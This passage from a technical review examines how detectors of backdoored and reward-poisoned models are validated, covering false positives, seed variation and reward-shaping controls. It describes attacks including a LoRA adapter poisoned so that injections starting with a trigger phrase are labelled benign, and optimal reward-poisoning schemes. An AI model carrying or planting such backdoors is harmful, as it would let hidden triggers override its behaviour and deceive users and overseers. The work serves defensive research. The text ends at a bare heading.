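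The results for the game Space Invaders are relevant to randomness at fixed weights. With the default attack, the F1 score was 1.0, so BIRD flagged none of the five clean policies. When Chen and colleagues compared the same clean policies with new backdoored ones trained with a larger trigger, the score was 0.833, which implies two false alarms. They probably reran BIRD's search on the clean policies and got different results, although the weights had not changed. If the F1 scores instead treat "clean" as the positive class, the errors were missed backdoors. Reporting $\phi$ for repeated searches on each clean policy would show whether the results vary at fixed weights.

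In these tests, Chen and colleagues assumed that all policies were well trained, with nearly optimal rewards. A clean policy trained under heavy noise might do less well and so pass BIRD's test too easily. Suppose rewards in a game range from 0 to 100 and the noisy policy earns 60. It can lose at most 60, so $\phi$ can never fall below −0.6, and BIRD cannot raise an alarm. BIRD would also miss a backdoored policy that earned 60. Anyone who uses noisy clean policies as controls for BIRD therefore needs backdoored policies with the same noise as positive controls. Chen and colleagues recommend a more conservative threshold for backdoored agents that perform below the optimum.

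### PolicyGuard and unfamiliar situations

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores individual time steps, so that it can raise an alarm before a backdoored agent does much harm. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. *PolicyGuard* fits this model to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment to predict the final reward from the agent's observations and actions. A new step's score is the model's uncertainty about it. Because the model was built for whole episodes, *PolicyGuard* completes the unfinished episode with endings from stored episodes, computes the uncertainty for each version, and averages the middle half of the results.

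This score measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not how random it is. Guo and Huang show that, for steps drawn from the same distribution as the stored episodes, the uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. If an agent often acts at random and did so during data collection, the model learns to treat this as normal. If the noise begins only after the model is fitted, it produces unfamiliar steps and the score rises. A control with the same amount of noise can therefore pass or fail depending on when the noise starts.

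Guo and Huang also prove that backdoored steps have a higher expected score than benign ones, but the proof assumes that backdoored steps lie further from the model's reference points, which represent normal behaviour. A benign step equally far from these points would also get a high score, so the theorem cannot show that the score is specific to backdoors.

PolicyGuard reached an average AUROC of about 0.86 across seven games, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign step. Against the attack by Rathbun and colleagues that keeps all rewards within the normal range, PolicyGuard detected 75% of backdoored steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with a false positive rate of about 10% in both. These rates are per step, so a clean episode of 200 steps, the maximum in these experiments, would produce about 20 false alarms. A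 rule that rejected an agent after any alarm would reject practically every clean agent.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard at fixed weights by adding random noise of increasing size to every observation. Detection held up while the magnitude was below 0.2 and got much worse above that, with Pong and Breakout more stable than the two competitive games. This comes close to a control for clean stochasticity, but the result is an AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If noise raised the scores of benign and backdoored steps by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same while the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rose, perhaps to 100%. To use the experiment as a negative control, one would set the threshold without noise and then report how many benign steps exceed it with noise. Guo and Huang note that nobody has validated the score under real-world conditions such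 as noisy sensors.

None of the main experiments on PolicyCleanse, BIRD and PolicyGuard include a benign policy deliberately trained under extra noise. PolicyCleanse comes closest to a full test at fixed weights, because Guo and colleagues ran the complete search on benign agents with many environment seeds.

### What remains open after a pass

If a detector raises no alarms when the same clean policies run again with new random draws, its alarms on poisoned policies are unlikely to be measurement noise. If it also raises none on clean policies that were trained under extra noise and act at least as unpredictably as the poisoned ones, generic unpredictability is an unlikely explanation too. This second conclusion holds only if the detector still flags poisoned policies with the same noise.

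Neither result shows how the detector would treat a clean policy from another training run. For example, a detector may measure how far a policy's weights are from those of a trusted reference. If the reference policy itself is run for a thousand episodes, with random actions and a new starting state each time, the distance will be exactly zero every time. The detector passes this control, but it may still flag the next clean policy that someone trains.

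## Seed changes: how much clean training runs differ from one another

Finding out how a detector treats another clean policy requires training one. The simplest way is to repeat the clean training with a new training seed.

### What the seed fixes

A computer produces its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. The training seed fixes a network's initial weights and the order of the training data. In reinforcement learning, it also fixes the random actions the agent takes while exploring, and often the random events in the environment during training.

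Many detectors have their own seed, in addition to the training and environment seeds, because they use random probes, a random search or a clustering method that starts from a random guess. A new training seed produces a new model, while a new environment or detector seed only produces a new measurement of an existing model. Suppose a researcher trains five models with different seeds and scores each model once, reusing its training seed as the detector seed. The scores may differ because of either seed. Scoring each model several times with different detector seeds would separate the two effects.

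Fixing the training seed does not guarantee the same model. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that a company may be unable to repeat a training run exactly, even with the data and method fixed, because of unpredictable parallel computation and small numerical differences.

Changing only the seed is the purest negative control for run-to-run variation, because everything the designer chose stays the same. There is also no dispute about whether the change might have planted a harmful behaviour, as there would be with altered rewards. But it is the weakest control for changes of objective, because clean agents learn from the same reward function whatever their seed, while a poisoned agent learns from a different one. Suppose a team retrains a delivery robot with a small extra penalty for battery use, and the robot starts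 taking new routes. A detector that responds to any change of objective would flag this robot, even if it had flagged none of a hundred clean robots trained with new seeds.

### Why more test episodes cannot replace more training runs

A detector that scores behaviour usually averages over many test episodes, or rollouts. If a run's mean score comes from $n$ independent rollouts, its variance across training runs is

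$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{S}) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between rollouts of the same trained policy. Only the second term shrinks with more rollouts. With $\sigma_b = 2$ and $\sigma_w = 5$, the standard deviation of the mean score is about 2.06 for 100 rollouts and 2.00 for 10,000. A hundred times as much testing has hardly made a difference.

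Using more training runs makes the estimate of the average clean score more precise. A thousand rollouts of one policy give a standard error of about 2.01. Spreading the same thousand rollouts over ten separately trained policies reduces it to 0.65. Using ten policies also lets the tester estimate $\sigma_b$, which is impossible with a single policy, however many rollouts the tester collects.

Extra rollouts can make a detector worse if its designer ignores $\sigma_b$, because they give a more precise mean for one policy without showing how much clean policies differ. Suppose a tester measures one clean policy over 100 rollouts and sets the threshold three standard errors above its mean. The standard error is 0.5, so the threshold is 1.5 above the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 30% of newly trained clean policies will exceed it. With 10,000 rollouts, the threshold is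 only 0.15 above the mean, and about 48% of new clean policies will exceed it.

### A weight statistic that worked at one size and failed at another

Seed variation overwhelmed a detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a preprint on language models. A LoRA adapter is a small set of trainable additions to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. People share adapters on public websites, and someone who downloads one usually can't check what went into its training.

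Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as benign or as injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model. The poisoned training sets also contained injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labeled "benign". An adapter that learns this backdoor labels injections that start with the phrase as benign. Adding 25 such examples to 546 ordinary ones made the attack succeed every time on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

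The detector reads only the weights. The adapter changes 196 weight matrices, and the size of the change to matrix $j$ is

$$f_j = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_j \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $\lVert \Delta W_j \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's dimensions. In other words, $f_j$ is the typical change per weight. The detector score is the standard deviation of the 196 values, so it measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes. Lelle tested this score at two model sizes (scores in units of $10^{-5}$):

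| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Range of clean scores | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Range of poisoned scores | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Average shift with poisoning | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Standard deviation of clean scores | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

At the smaller size, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. Lelle describes the gap between the groups as about ten times the spread of the clean group, but going by the ranges, it is about a third of that spread. Single adapters trained with 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 11.01 and 11.13, well above the clean range, although the trigger worked only 0% and 1.7% of the time. The score seems to rise when the training set contains the extra examples, whether or not they install a backdoor. Changing the seed can't test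 this, because the clean adapters were all trained on the ordinary data alone.

At 7 billion parameters, the attack worked better, succeeding 96% of the time with 15 poisoned examples, but the score failed. Eleven of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. None of the other weight statistics Lelle tried did much better, and the best had an AUROC of 0.697.

Sorting the adapters by seed shows why. Adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and those with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42, regardless of how many poisoned examples their training data contained. An adapter's seed was a better predictor of its score than whether it had been poisoned.

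Lelle had considered three explanations for the failure after an earlier comparison with a single seed:

- Too few clean adapters. Lelle rejected this, because the four clean adapters already covered most of the poisoned range, and adding more could never lower the highest clean score.
- A weaker signal in a larger model. The data supported this. The average shift shrank to about a ninth of its former size while the spread among clean adapters roughly doubled.
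- A change in where the backdoor sits. The data partly supported this. At both sizes, poisoning enlarged the changes to the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one word position at a time) more than the changes to the attention parts, but a different matrix within those blocks grew most.

Differences in seed may account for part of the small shift that remains at 7 billion parameters. Seed 42 gives high scores at any level of poisoning, and nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used it, compared with one of the four clean adapters. Fifteen of the poisoned adapters divide evenly among three seeds, and their average score is 6.14, almost the same as the clean average of 6.13.

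Lelle attributes the variation to the initial weights, but the same seed also fixed the data order and the choice of examples to poison. Clean adapters are trained without poisoned examples, so the spread among them comes from the initial weights, the data order or both. Separating the two effects would require runs that change one and hold the other fixed.

Lelle recommends a behavioural detector instead. It puts each of 20 phrases in front of the injection prompts and records how often the adapter wrongly calls them benign. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate. The threshold of 0.025 came from four clean adapters at the smaller size. At 7 billion parameters, the poisoned adapters scored 0.382 or more and the clean one scored 0.016. The gap is large, but one clean adapter can't show how much the score varies with the seed at that size. In a later experiment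 on the smaller model, with about 45 phrases, a clean adapter scored 0.031 and would have raised an alarm. A longer list gives more chances for one phrase to have an unusually high rate. The threshold also leaves little room for error, since with 60 test prompts a score of 0.03 means about two mistakes on the phrase with the highest rate.

### Two seeds out of five

A false positive rate averaged over seeds can describe none of the runs behind it. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a preprint on image classifiers, tested a detector that searches a training set for poisoned images. One part of it, activation clustering, works in four steps:

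1. It records the trained network's activations for every training image.
2. It takes the images with one label at a time and condenses each image's activations to 10 numbers.
3. It splits these images into two clusters.
4. If the smaller cluster contains at most 35% of the images with that label, it flags all of them.

The 35% limit is there because the method always produces two clusters, even when all the images are clean.

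Tamang trained five networks on the clean version of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten equal classes, changing only the seed. The detector flagged 1,731 clean images (3.46%) with one seed, 1,499 (3.00%) with another, and none with the other three. On a set of 4,708 chest X-rays, it flagged no clean images with any of five seeds.

Tamang doesn't establish the cause, but suggests that some networks may group images by features unrelated to poisoning, such as subtypes within a class. The counts are consistent with this. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so 1,731 images would be 34.6% of one class, just under the 35% limit, and 1,499 would be 30%. Perhaps one class in each of these two networks split unevenly enough to put its smaller cluster below the limit, while every smaller cluster in the other three networks was above it. If so, a tiny change in one cluster's size could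 raise the number of false alarms from zero to more than 1,700.

The average over the five seeds, 1.3%, would mislead anyone planning to use the detector, because a user who trains one network will probably see either no false alarms or well over a thousand. Images in the same cluster also share one decision, so the 50,000 images are not separate tests of the detector. The sample size for estimating how often a clean network produces false alarms is five.

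The clustering step also uses random numbers, so the training seed may not explain all of the variation. Clustering the same network's activations several times would show how much comes from the detector.

The three runs in which activation clustering flagged nothing are also less reassuring than they look, because the method can miss a working backdoor. When Tamang poisoned 10% of the training images, the backdoor worked 97% of the time, yet activation clustering flagged nothing with any seed. At that rate, half of the images with the attacker's chosen label were poisoned, so the smaller cluster probably exceeded the 35% limit.

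### Thousands of clean models

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, produced clean models on a much larger scale. It paid research teams to build detectors for trojans, its word for backdoors, and tested the detectors without telling the teams which models contained trojans. The programme produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models came in sets, ranging from about two dozen large language models to 2,664 text classifiers. Most sets had a public part for training detectors, a hidden part for testing them, and a second hidden part for checking whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

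About 1,900 of the models were reinforcement-learning agents, some with backdoors created by altering rewards. In Randomized LavaWorld (814 agents), the agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which can also appear by chance in the ordinary game. In the poisoned version, an agent that has seen the cross is rewarded for stepping into that lava and gets no reward for reaching the goal. The programme's staff could also make the cross appear more often during training. If they did this only for the poisoned agents, those agents differed from the clean ones in what they saw as well as in their rewards, and training clean agents with new seeds would not reproduce that difference.

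Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme. A badly trained clean model may consistently mistake one kind of input for another, which looks much like a backdoor. The staff therefore tried to make all models highly accurate and robust to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). The research teams still had to add filters for false alarms, which were often ordinary mistakes by clean models.

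These accuracy requirements also make the clean models an easier test for a detector. The programme left out another 28,235 models, some for low accuracy and others because they were surplus. Ordinary users may well have models that would have failed the accuracy check, and a detector could raise more false alarms on those than on the selected ones. A designer who discards seeds that produced inaccurate models should at least run the detector on those models and report the results separately.

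Reese and colleagues found that the starting point of training matters too. When every model began from its own random weights, the finished weights differed greatly. Fine-tuning copies of one existing model moved the weights only a little, and detection was easier for detectors that read weights because they could examine the difference from the original. A low false positive rate on fine-tuned models may therefore not hold for models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning doesn't always solve the problem, though. In Lelle's results, all the adapters at one size shared a base model, yet variation between seeds still masked the poisoning. The detector read the adapters' own weights, which start from random values.

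AUROC became the programme's main measure. It is useful for ranking detectors, but it doesn't give the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. PolicyGuard's noise test has the same limitation.

### Mystery shopping with fourteen clean models

Berta and colleagues designed their method around clean models trained with different seeds. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a company, as a mystery shopper would, to find out whether the company added a backdoor. The authority chooses the training data and knows the training method. The study covers image classifiers and what the paper calls semantic backdoors. The trigger is a category of unrelated natural images, which the attacker adds to the training set under an existing label.

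The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own. The clean ones differ only in the seeds for initial weights and data order, which stand for the freedom that an honest company has. The score of a suspect model $\theta$ is its median distance from the clean models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{14}$:

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}\{d(\theta, \theta_1), \dots, d(\theta, \theta_{14})\}$$

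A clean model from the pool is not compared with itself. The threshold is the value that best separates the pool's clean models from its poisoned ones. Using a pool instead of a single reference model makes it possible to measure how much clean models normally differ.

How different two clean models appear depends on the distance measure. Berta and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who found that changing only the initial weights greatly changes the boundaries between a classifier's categories. A distance based on inputs near those boundaries would make clean models look very different, so Berta and colleagues instead give both models the same images and compare their raw outputs over the whole set.

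They tested the method by removing one model at a time, setting the threshold with the rest, and classifying the removed model. They report Youden's J, the share of poisoned models flagged plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1. With 14 models of each kind, a J of 1.00 means no errors and 0.86 means two errors. Using ordinary test images, the method scored 0.86 on standard CIFAR-10 models and 1.00 on models that had gone through adversarial training, which trains a network to resist slightly altered inputs. For Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it scored 0.86 with standard training and 1.00 or 0.86 with adversarial training, depending on the strength of the adversarial training.

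A J of 0.86 doesn't show whether the two errors were false alarms or missed backdoors, which have very different consequences for an honest company. Even a perfect J rests on only 14 clean models, too few to exclude a false positive rate of 10%. Berta and colleagues tried 100 combinations of test images, distance measures and ways of summarising the distances, and chose among them after seeing the results, which may have inflated the scores. When they applied the chosen distance to three other kinds of network, again with ordinary test images, J was 1.00 for two of them and 0.86 for the third, so the good results were probably not just luck.

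The comparison with other detectors shows why positive controls are necessary. One of them, DFTND, raised no false alarms on the CIFAR-10 models, but only because it classified every model as clean. Its highest score was 14.22, below its threshold of 100.

Seed changes are a good control here because the authority dictates nearly everything else. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't assume the other settings were fixed, and a detector that works well across seeds can still fail when another harmless setting changes. When Lelle doubled the rank of the adapters, which determines how many trainable numbers they contain, the old threshold flagged all three clean adapters.

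Even the mystery shopping study doesn't rule out that its score rises whenever a model has trained on additional, unrelated pictures. Berta and colleagues noticed that many poisoned models tended to give the poisoned label to all sorts of unfamiliar images, not only those from the backdoor category. An honest company that added some harmless pictures to one category might therefore get the same result. The 14 clean models don't test this possibility, because they all trained on the original data.

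## Reward changes that are not attacks

A new training seed does not change the reward function, so testing a detector against harmless reward changes requires controls that change the reward without an attack. These changes must not have the same effect as an attack.

### The attacker's problem

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, treat targeted reward poisoning as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the environment and its true reward function $\bar R$, and has a target policy $\pi_\dagger$ in mind. The task is to find the reward function closest to $\bar R$ under which the target policy is the best one by a margin $\epsilon$:

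$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_R^{\pi_\dagger} \ge \rho_R^{\pi}+\epsilon \ \text{ for every other deterministic policy } \pi.$$

Here $R$ lists one reward for each state-action pair, and the distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The score $\rho_R^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward. The problem has exactly one solution if every policy has some chance of reaching every state. The attacker only has to check that the target policy beats the policies that differ from it in a single state.

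Suppose a state has two actions, A with reward 1.0 and B with reward 0.8. An attacker wants the learner to choose B, with B's reward 0.1 higher than A's, so the difference between the rewards has to change by 0.3. The smallest attack splits this change equally, lowering A's reward to 0.85 and raising B's to 0.95, and has size $\sqrt{0.15^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.212$. Lowering only A's reward by 0.3 would have the same effect on the choice, but the attack would have size 0.3.

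Because this attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary, B leads by exactly the required margin. In a larger environment, many alternatives to the target policy may trail it by exactly the same amount, which is closer to a poisoning-specific signature than any measure of how far the rewards moved. But equal gaps aren't conclusive, because rewards that take only a few values can produce them without an attack, and an attacker who changes the rewards slightly more than necessary can make the gaps uneven. Banihashem and colleagues also prove a result that allows for an innocent explanation, in which the observed reward function is the true one. The attack makes no change to a reward function that already favours the target policy by the required margin.

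The paper uses this structure for a defence, which, unlike a detector, does not have to determine whether an attack took place. The defence picks the policy that does best in the worst case over all true reward functions that could lie behind the observed rewards. In the example, if the defender knows the margin, the possible true rewards are $0.85+\alpha$ for A and $0.95-\alpha$ for B, for any $\alpha$ of zero or more. The defence then chooses each action half the time and earns 0.9 on average, whatever $\alpha$ is. If there was an attack, this beats the 0.8 that the agent would really get from B. If the rewards were genuine, the defence earns 0.05 less per step than always choosing B.

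### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Several alterations of the same size as the attack have no effect on which action is better:

| Change | Reward for A | Reward for B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Cheapest attack | 0.85 | 0.95 | B |
| Add 0.15 to both | 1.15 | 0.95 | A |
| Multiply both by 1.166 | 1.17 | 0.93 | A |
| Random fixed change of size 0.212 | varies | varies | B in about 27% of draws |

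**Positive rescaling.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies keep their order. Learning can still change, because larger rewards usually produce larger updates, much as a higher learning rate would. The order may also change if software clips the rescaled rewards. For example, if A earns 1 and the alternative earns 0.8, multiplying by 1.3 gives 1.3 and 1.04. Clipping at 1 then makes both rewards 1, so they no longer favor A. A researcher should therefore check the rewards that reach the learning algorithm as well as the intended ones.

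Adding a constant to every reward gives all policies the same extra return if every episode has the same length, or if the task never ends and later rewards are discounted. But it can change which policy is best if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent in a maze can reach the exit in 5 steps and receive a reward of 10, or wander until the episode ends after 50 steps and receive nothing. With an extra reward of 1 per step and no discounting, the agent gets 15 for leaving and 50 for wandering. Even an extra 0.25 per step makes wandering the better choice. The researcher can fix this control by giving the agent the extra reward for the unused steps when it leaves early.

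**Potential-based shaping.** Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. Done carelessly, this teaches the wrong lesson. An agent that gets a bonus for every step towards the goal, and loses nothing for stepping back, can earn more by walking to and fro than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known "bugs" of this sort to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state, and adds

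$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma=1$, a step closer earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so walking to and fro earns nothing. With $\gamma<1$ and a bounded potential, the extra rewards over an endless run add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

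because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the one at the start. The total depends only on where the agent begins, so shaping cannot change which policy is best. If episodes can end, one term for the final state is left over, and the researcher has to set the potential of every end state to zero.

A constant shift of $k$ in an endless discounted task is the special case in which every state has the potential $-k/(1-\gamma)$. The shift fails in tasks like the maze because the rule about end states doesn't allow this potential.

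Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that no other added reward is safe in every environment. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* point out that this result assumes the environment's transitions could be anything. In a particular environment, other changes may be harmless. For example, lowering B from 0.8 to 0.6 is not shaping, yet A stays the better action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the earlier theorem by describing all reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

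Shaping may be a milder control than it looks. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) considers learners that keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. It proves that shaping the rewards leads such a learner to make the same updates as leaving them unshaped and adding the potential to its initial Q-values. For these learners, a shaping control amounts to a different starting point, so it tests much the same thing as a new seed. Only a detector that inspects the rewards themselves would necessarily detect a difference.

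Shaping can, however, be a demanding control for a detector that inspects a value network. It lowers the optimal value of each state by exactly that state's potential. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe an extreme case in which the potential equals the optimal value function, so the new optimal value is zero everywhere. A designer can therefore change the network's predictions at will without changing the best policy. BIRD, the detector that searches for inputs with a high predicted reward, would be a good candidate for this test.

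Random reward errors that average zero don't change any policy's expected return, but they make learning harder. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) describes noise that preserves the optimal policy but slows training, or even destroys it if the critic (the part of the learner that predicts reward) has too few samples. A control trained on noisy rewards can therefore simply be a bad policy, so researchers should report its ordinary return along with its detector score.

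The errors average out only if the learner sees enough of them. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the learner tries A and B ten times each. B will have the higher average reward about 19% of the time. After a hundred tries each, this falls to about 0.2%. An agent that learns from a stored dataset cannot collect new samples, so noise added once to rarely visited parts of that dataset acts like a fixed change to the rewards.

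Zero-mean noise can also become biased before it reaches the learner. If the software clips rewards to the range from 0 to 1, the same noise leaves average rewards of about 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, which removes nearly half of A's advantage. A faulty sensor may distort high rewards more than low ones. If it reads 1.0 as 0.5 half the time and reads 0.8 correctly, A averages 0.75 and B becomes the better action. Chen, Zhu and Perrault model such errors by dividing the reward range into intervals and setting the probability that a reward in one interval is moved to each of the others. Their scheme could generate pairs of controls that have similar amounts of noise but differ in whether the noise changes the best policy.

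Some learners barely respond to changes in reward. In behavioural cloning, the agent copies the actions in recorded demonstrations and makes no direct use of the rewards. Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, flipped the sign of every positive reward in up to 100% of the recorded episodes of simulated robots. Their version of cloning kept 80–90% of its normal performance on two of the four robots, while a method that learns from rewards fell to returns below −1,000 on two. If a detector did not flag altered rewards in a cloning agent, that would prove very little, because the alteration hardly affects the policy.

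### A random change of the same size

Rescaling, shifts and shaping have a structure that attacks lack. A researcher may prefer to draw a random direction, change the rewards by the same Euclidean distance as the attack, and keep the change fixed throughout training. This looks like the attack with its purpose removed. In the example, the change to B minus the change to A is

$$0.3\cos\varphi,$$

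where $\varphi$ is the angle between the random direction and the direction of the attack. B becomes the better action when this exceeds 0.2, so $\varphi$ must be less than about 48 degrees either way. That covers 27% of all directions. In those draws the control does what the attacker wanted, although B's lead is always smaller than 0.1 unless the draw happens to match the attack exactly.

In larger tasks, a random change to the rewards can affect the policy very differently from an attack of the same size. If a task has 50 separate copies of this choice and an attacker wants B in all of them, the attack has a size of 1.5. A random change of that size makes B better in about nine of the 50 states on average and practically never in all of them. The control therefore doesn't install the target policy, but nearly every draw changes the best policy in at least one state. If the attacker wants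 B in only one of the 50 states, the attack has a size of 0.212 again. A random change of that size is spread over 100 rewards and almost certainly changes no choice at all.

Researchers therefore need to screen random controls before using them. In a small environment, they can compute the best policy under the altered rewards. In a large one, they can train the agent and test it for the target behaviour. The draws then fall into three groups:

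- The best policy is unchanged. An alarm means that the detector reacts to altered rewards or to their side effects on learning.
- The best policy has changed, but not to the target. An alarm means that the detector may react to any change of objective.
- The target behaviour has become the best one. These runs contain the mechanism, and an alarm on them is correct.

Discarding every sampled reward change that alters the best policy would leave controls that are too easy to tell apart from poisoned agents, because poisoned agents do learn a new objective. Ordinary redesigns, such as adding a penalty for battery use to a delivery robot's reward, also belong in the middle group.

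### Reward noise in Plan2Cleanse

Few detectors have been tested with altered rewards. The closest to such a test is in *Plan2Cleanse*, the 2026 detector that looks for opponent moves that make a suspect agent fail. It builds a tree of possible move sequences, tries them in a simulator, and searches more in the branches where the suspect's reward has dropped the most, whereas PolicyCleanse trains an opponent.

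What counts as a trigger depends on the environment. For the human-like figure and the ant, Chen and colleagues replay each candidate sequence and apply PolicyCleanse's rules, which require a fall for the figure and an unusually large loss for the ant. However, they set the ant's threshold using 500 random move sequences instead of a motionless opponent. In a simulated wireless network, a trigger has to break another user's connection. The full search found no triggers in benign models in any environment.

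Chen and colleagues tested their detector with noisy rewards by adding zero-mean normal noise to the reward at every time step. Detection rates for the ant and the human-like figure stayed roughly constant as the noise grew, and the detector produced no false positives in 100,000 episodes.

The noise seems to have entered only the detector's search. Plan2Cleanse never retrains the suspect policy, and the paper describes the noise level as one more detector setting, with the others unchanged. But it doesn't state that the suspects were trained on clean rewards. If they were, the experiment belongs with clean stochasticity, and it shows that the search still works when its measurements are noisy. How the detector would treat a policy that had learned from noisy rewards remains untested.

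There are also reasons to expect no false alarms in this test. Reward noise can send the search down less useful branches, but it can't make the human-like figure fall over. For the ant, replaying a candidate sequence draws new noise, so one that looked damaging by chance will usually look ordinary when replayed. If the 500 reference sequences carry the same noise, the noise also raises the threshold. At the main experiments' limit of 1,000 episodes per search, the 100,000 episodes amount to only about a hundred full searches, and the paper doesn't report how many separately trained benign policies they cover.

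One result for Atari games suggests that benign models don't always score near zero. The detector divides the screen into 49 patches, blanks out one at a time, and looks for frames in which exactly one patch changes the agent's action. Each such frame counts as one vote for that patch. In backdoored agents, the trigger region received 70–94% of the votes. In the benign model, the top patch received 9 of 18 votes. Chen and colleagues discount this because 9 votes from 1,000 frames is only 0.9%. But the backdoored agent with a square trigger had 14 votes for the trigger region, which is 1.4% if it too was tested on 1,000 frames, so the two agents differ little on that measure.

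A fuller control would train new benign policies with noisy, shaped and randomly altered rewards, confirm that none has learned the target behaviour, and then run the complete search on each. No detector of reward poisoning seems to have been tested this way. *Bait (2026)*, a preprint on language-model agents, addresses a related problem by probing a reward function for signs that it is harmful. Under stated assumptions about how harmful rewards behave, its main theorem limits the probability of missing a harmful reward function, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. The theorem does not limit the false positive rate on harmless reward functions, which can be high even when the detector misses very few harmful ones.

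### Environments where poisoning cannot succeed

A run can also contain an attacker and still end without the target behaviour. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues work out when this must happen in linear environments, where a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state-action pair. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, and the probabilities of moving between states are also linear in them. Since the learner estimates weights that all actions share, a false reward for one action also changes what it expects from others.

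Their test looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible lead:

$$\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\ \ge\ \epsilon+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)$$

for every state $s$ that the target policy visits and every other action $a$, where $Q$ is the expected return from an action. The false weights must leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged, so that the attacker pays nothing once the learner complies, and they must stay below a fixed size. If $\epsilon^*$ is above zero, an attack can succeed with a total alteration that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. If it is zero or negative, every successful attack on some standard learners needs a total that keeps growing in proportion to that length.

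A heater with three settings shows how an attack can be impossible. The low, medium and high settings give rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the learner assumes that the reward follows a straight line. An attacker who wants the learner to choose the high setting can leave its reward at 0.3 and lower medium to 0.2 and low to 0.1, which keeps the rewards on a straight line. An attacker who wants the learner to choose the medium setting cannot succeed, because any sloping line has its highest point at one end and a flat line produces a tie, so $\epsilon^*$ is zero.

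If each state-action pair has its own independent reward, as with A and B, the attacker is constrained by a limit on how much each reward can be changed. With a limit of 0.1, the attacker can at most make the rewards of A and B equal, at 0.9. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that their condition reproduces a threshold of this type that Zhang and colleagues found in 2020.

They also measure an attack's size differently from Banihashem and colleagues. To give B a lead of 0.1, their attack lowers only A's reward, by 0.3, and only when the learner chooses A. If that happens 1,000 times in 100,000 steps, the total alteration is 300. The attack that shifts both rewards by 0.15 would alter every step, for a total of 15,000. A control described as "the same size as the attack" therefore needs a stated measure of size.

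Real control tasks aren't linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues learned approximate linear descriptions of three simulated ones (a car on a hill, a running robot and a pendulum). Training these descriptions is random, so the same task was classed as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. They collected 100 environments of each type. In those classed as vulnerable, the learner ended up with the attacker's behaviour 97–100% of the time, depending on the task. In those classed as robust, the attack failed 88–93% of the time, so a researcher can't label a run as a failed attack from that classification alone.

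### Failed attacks as controls

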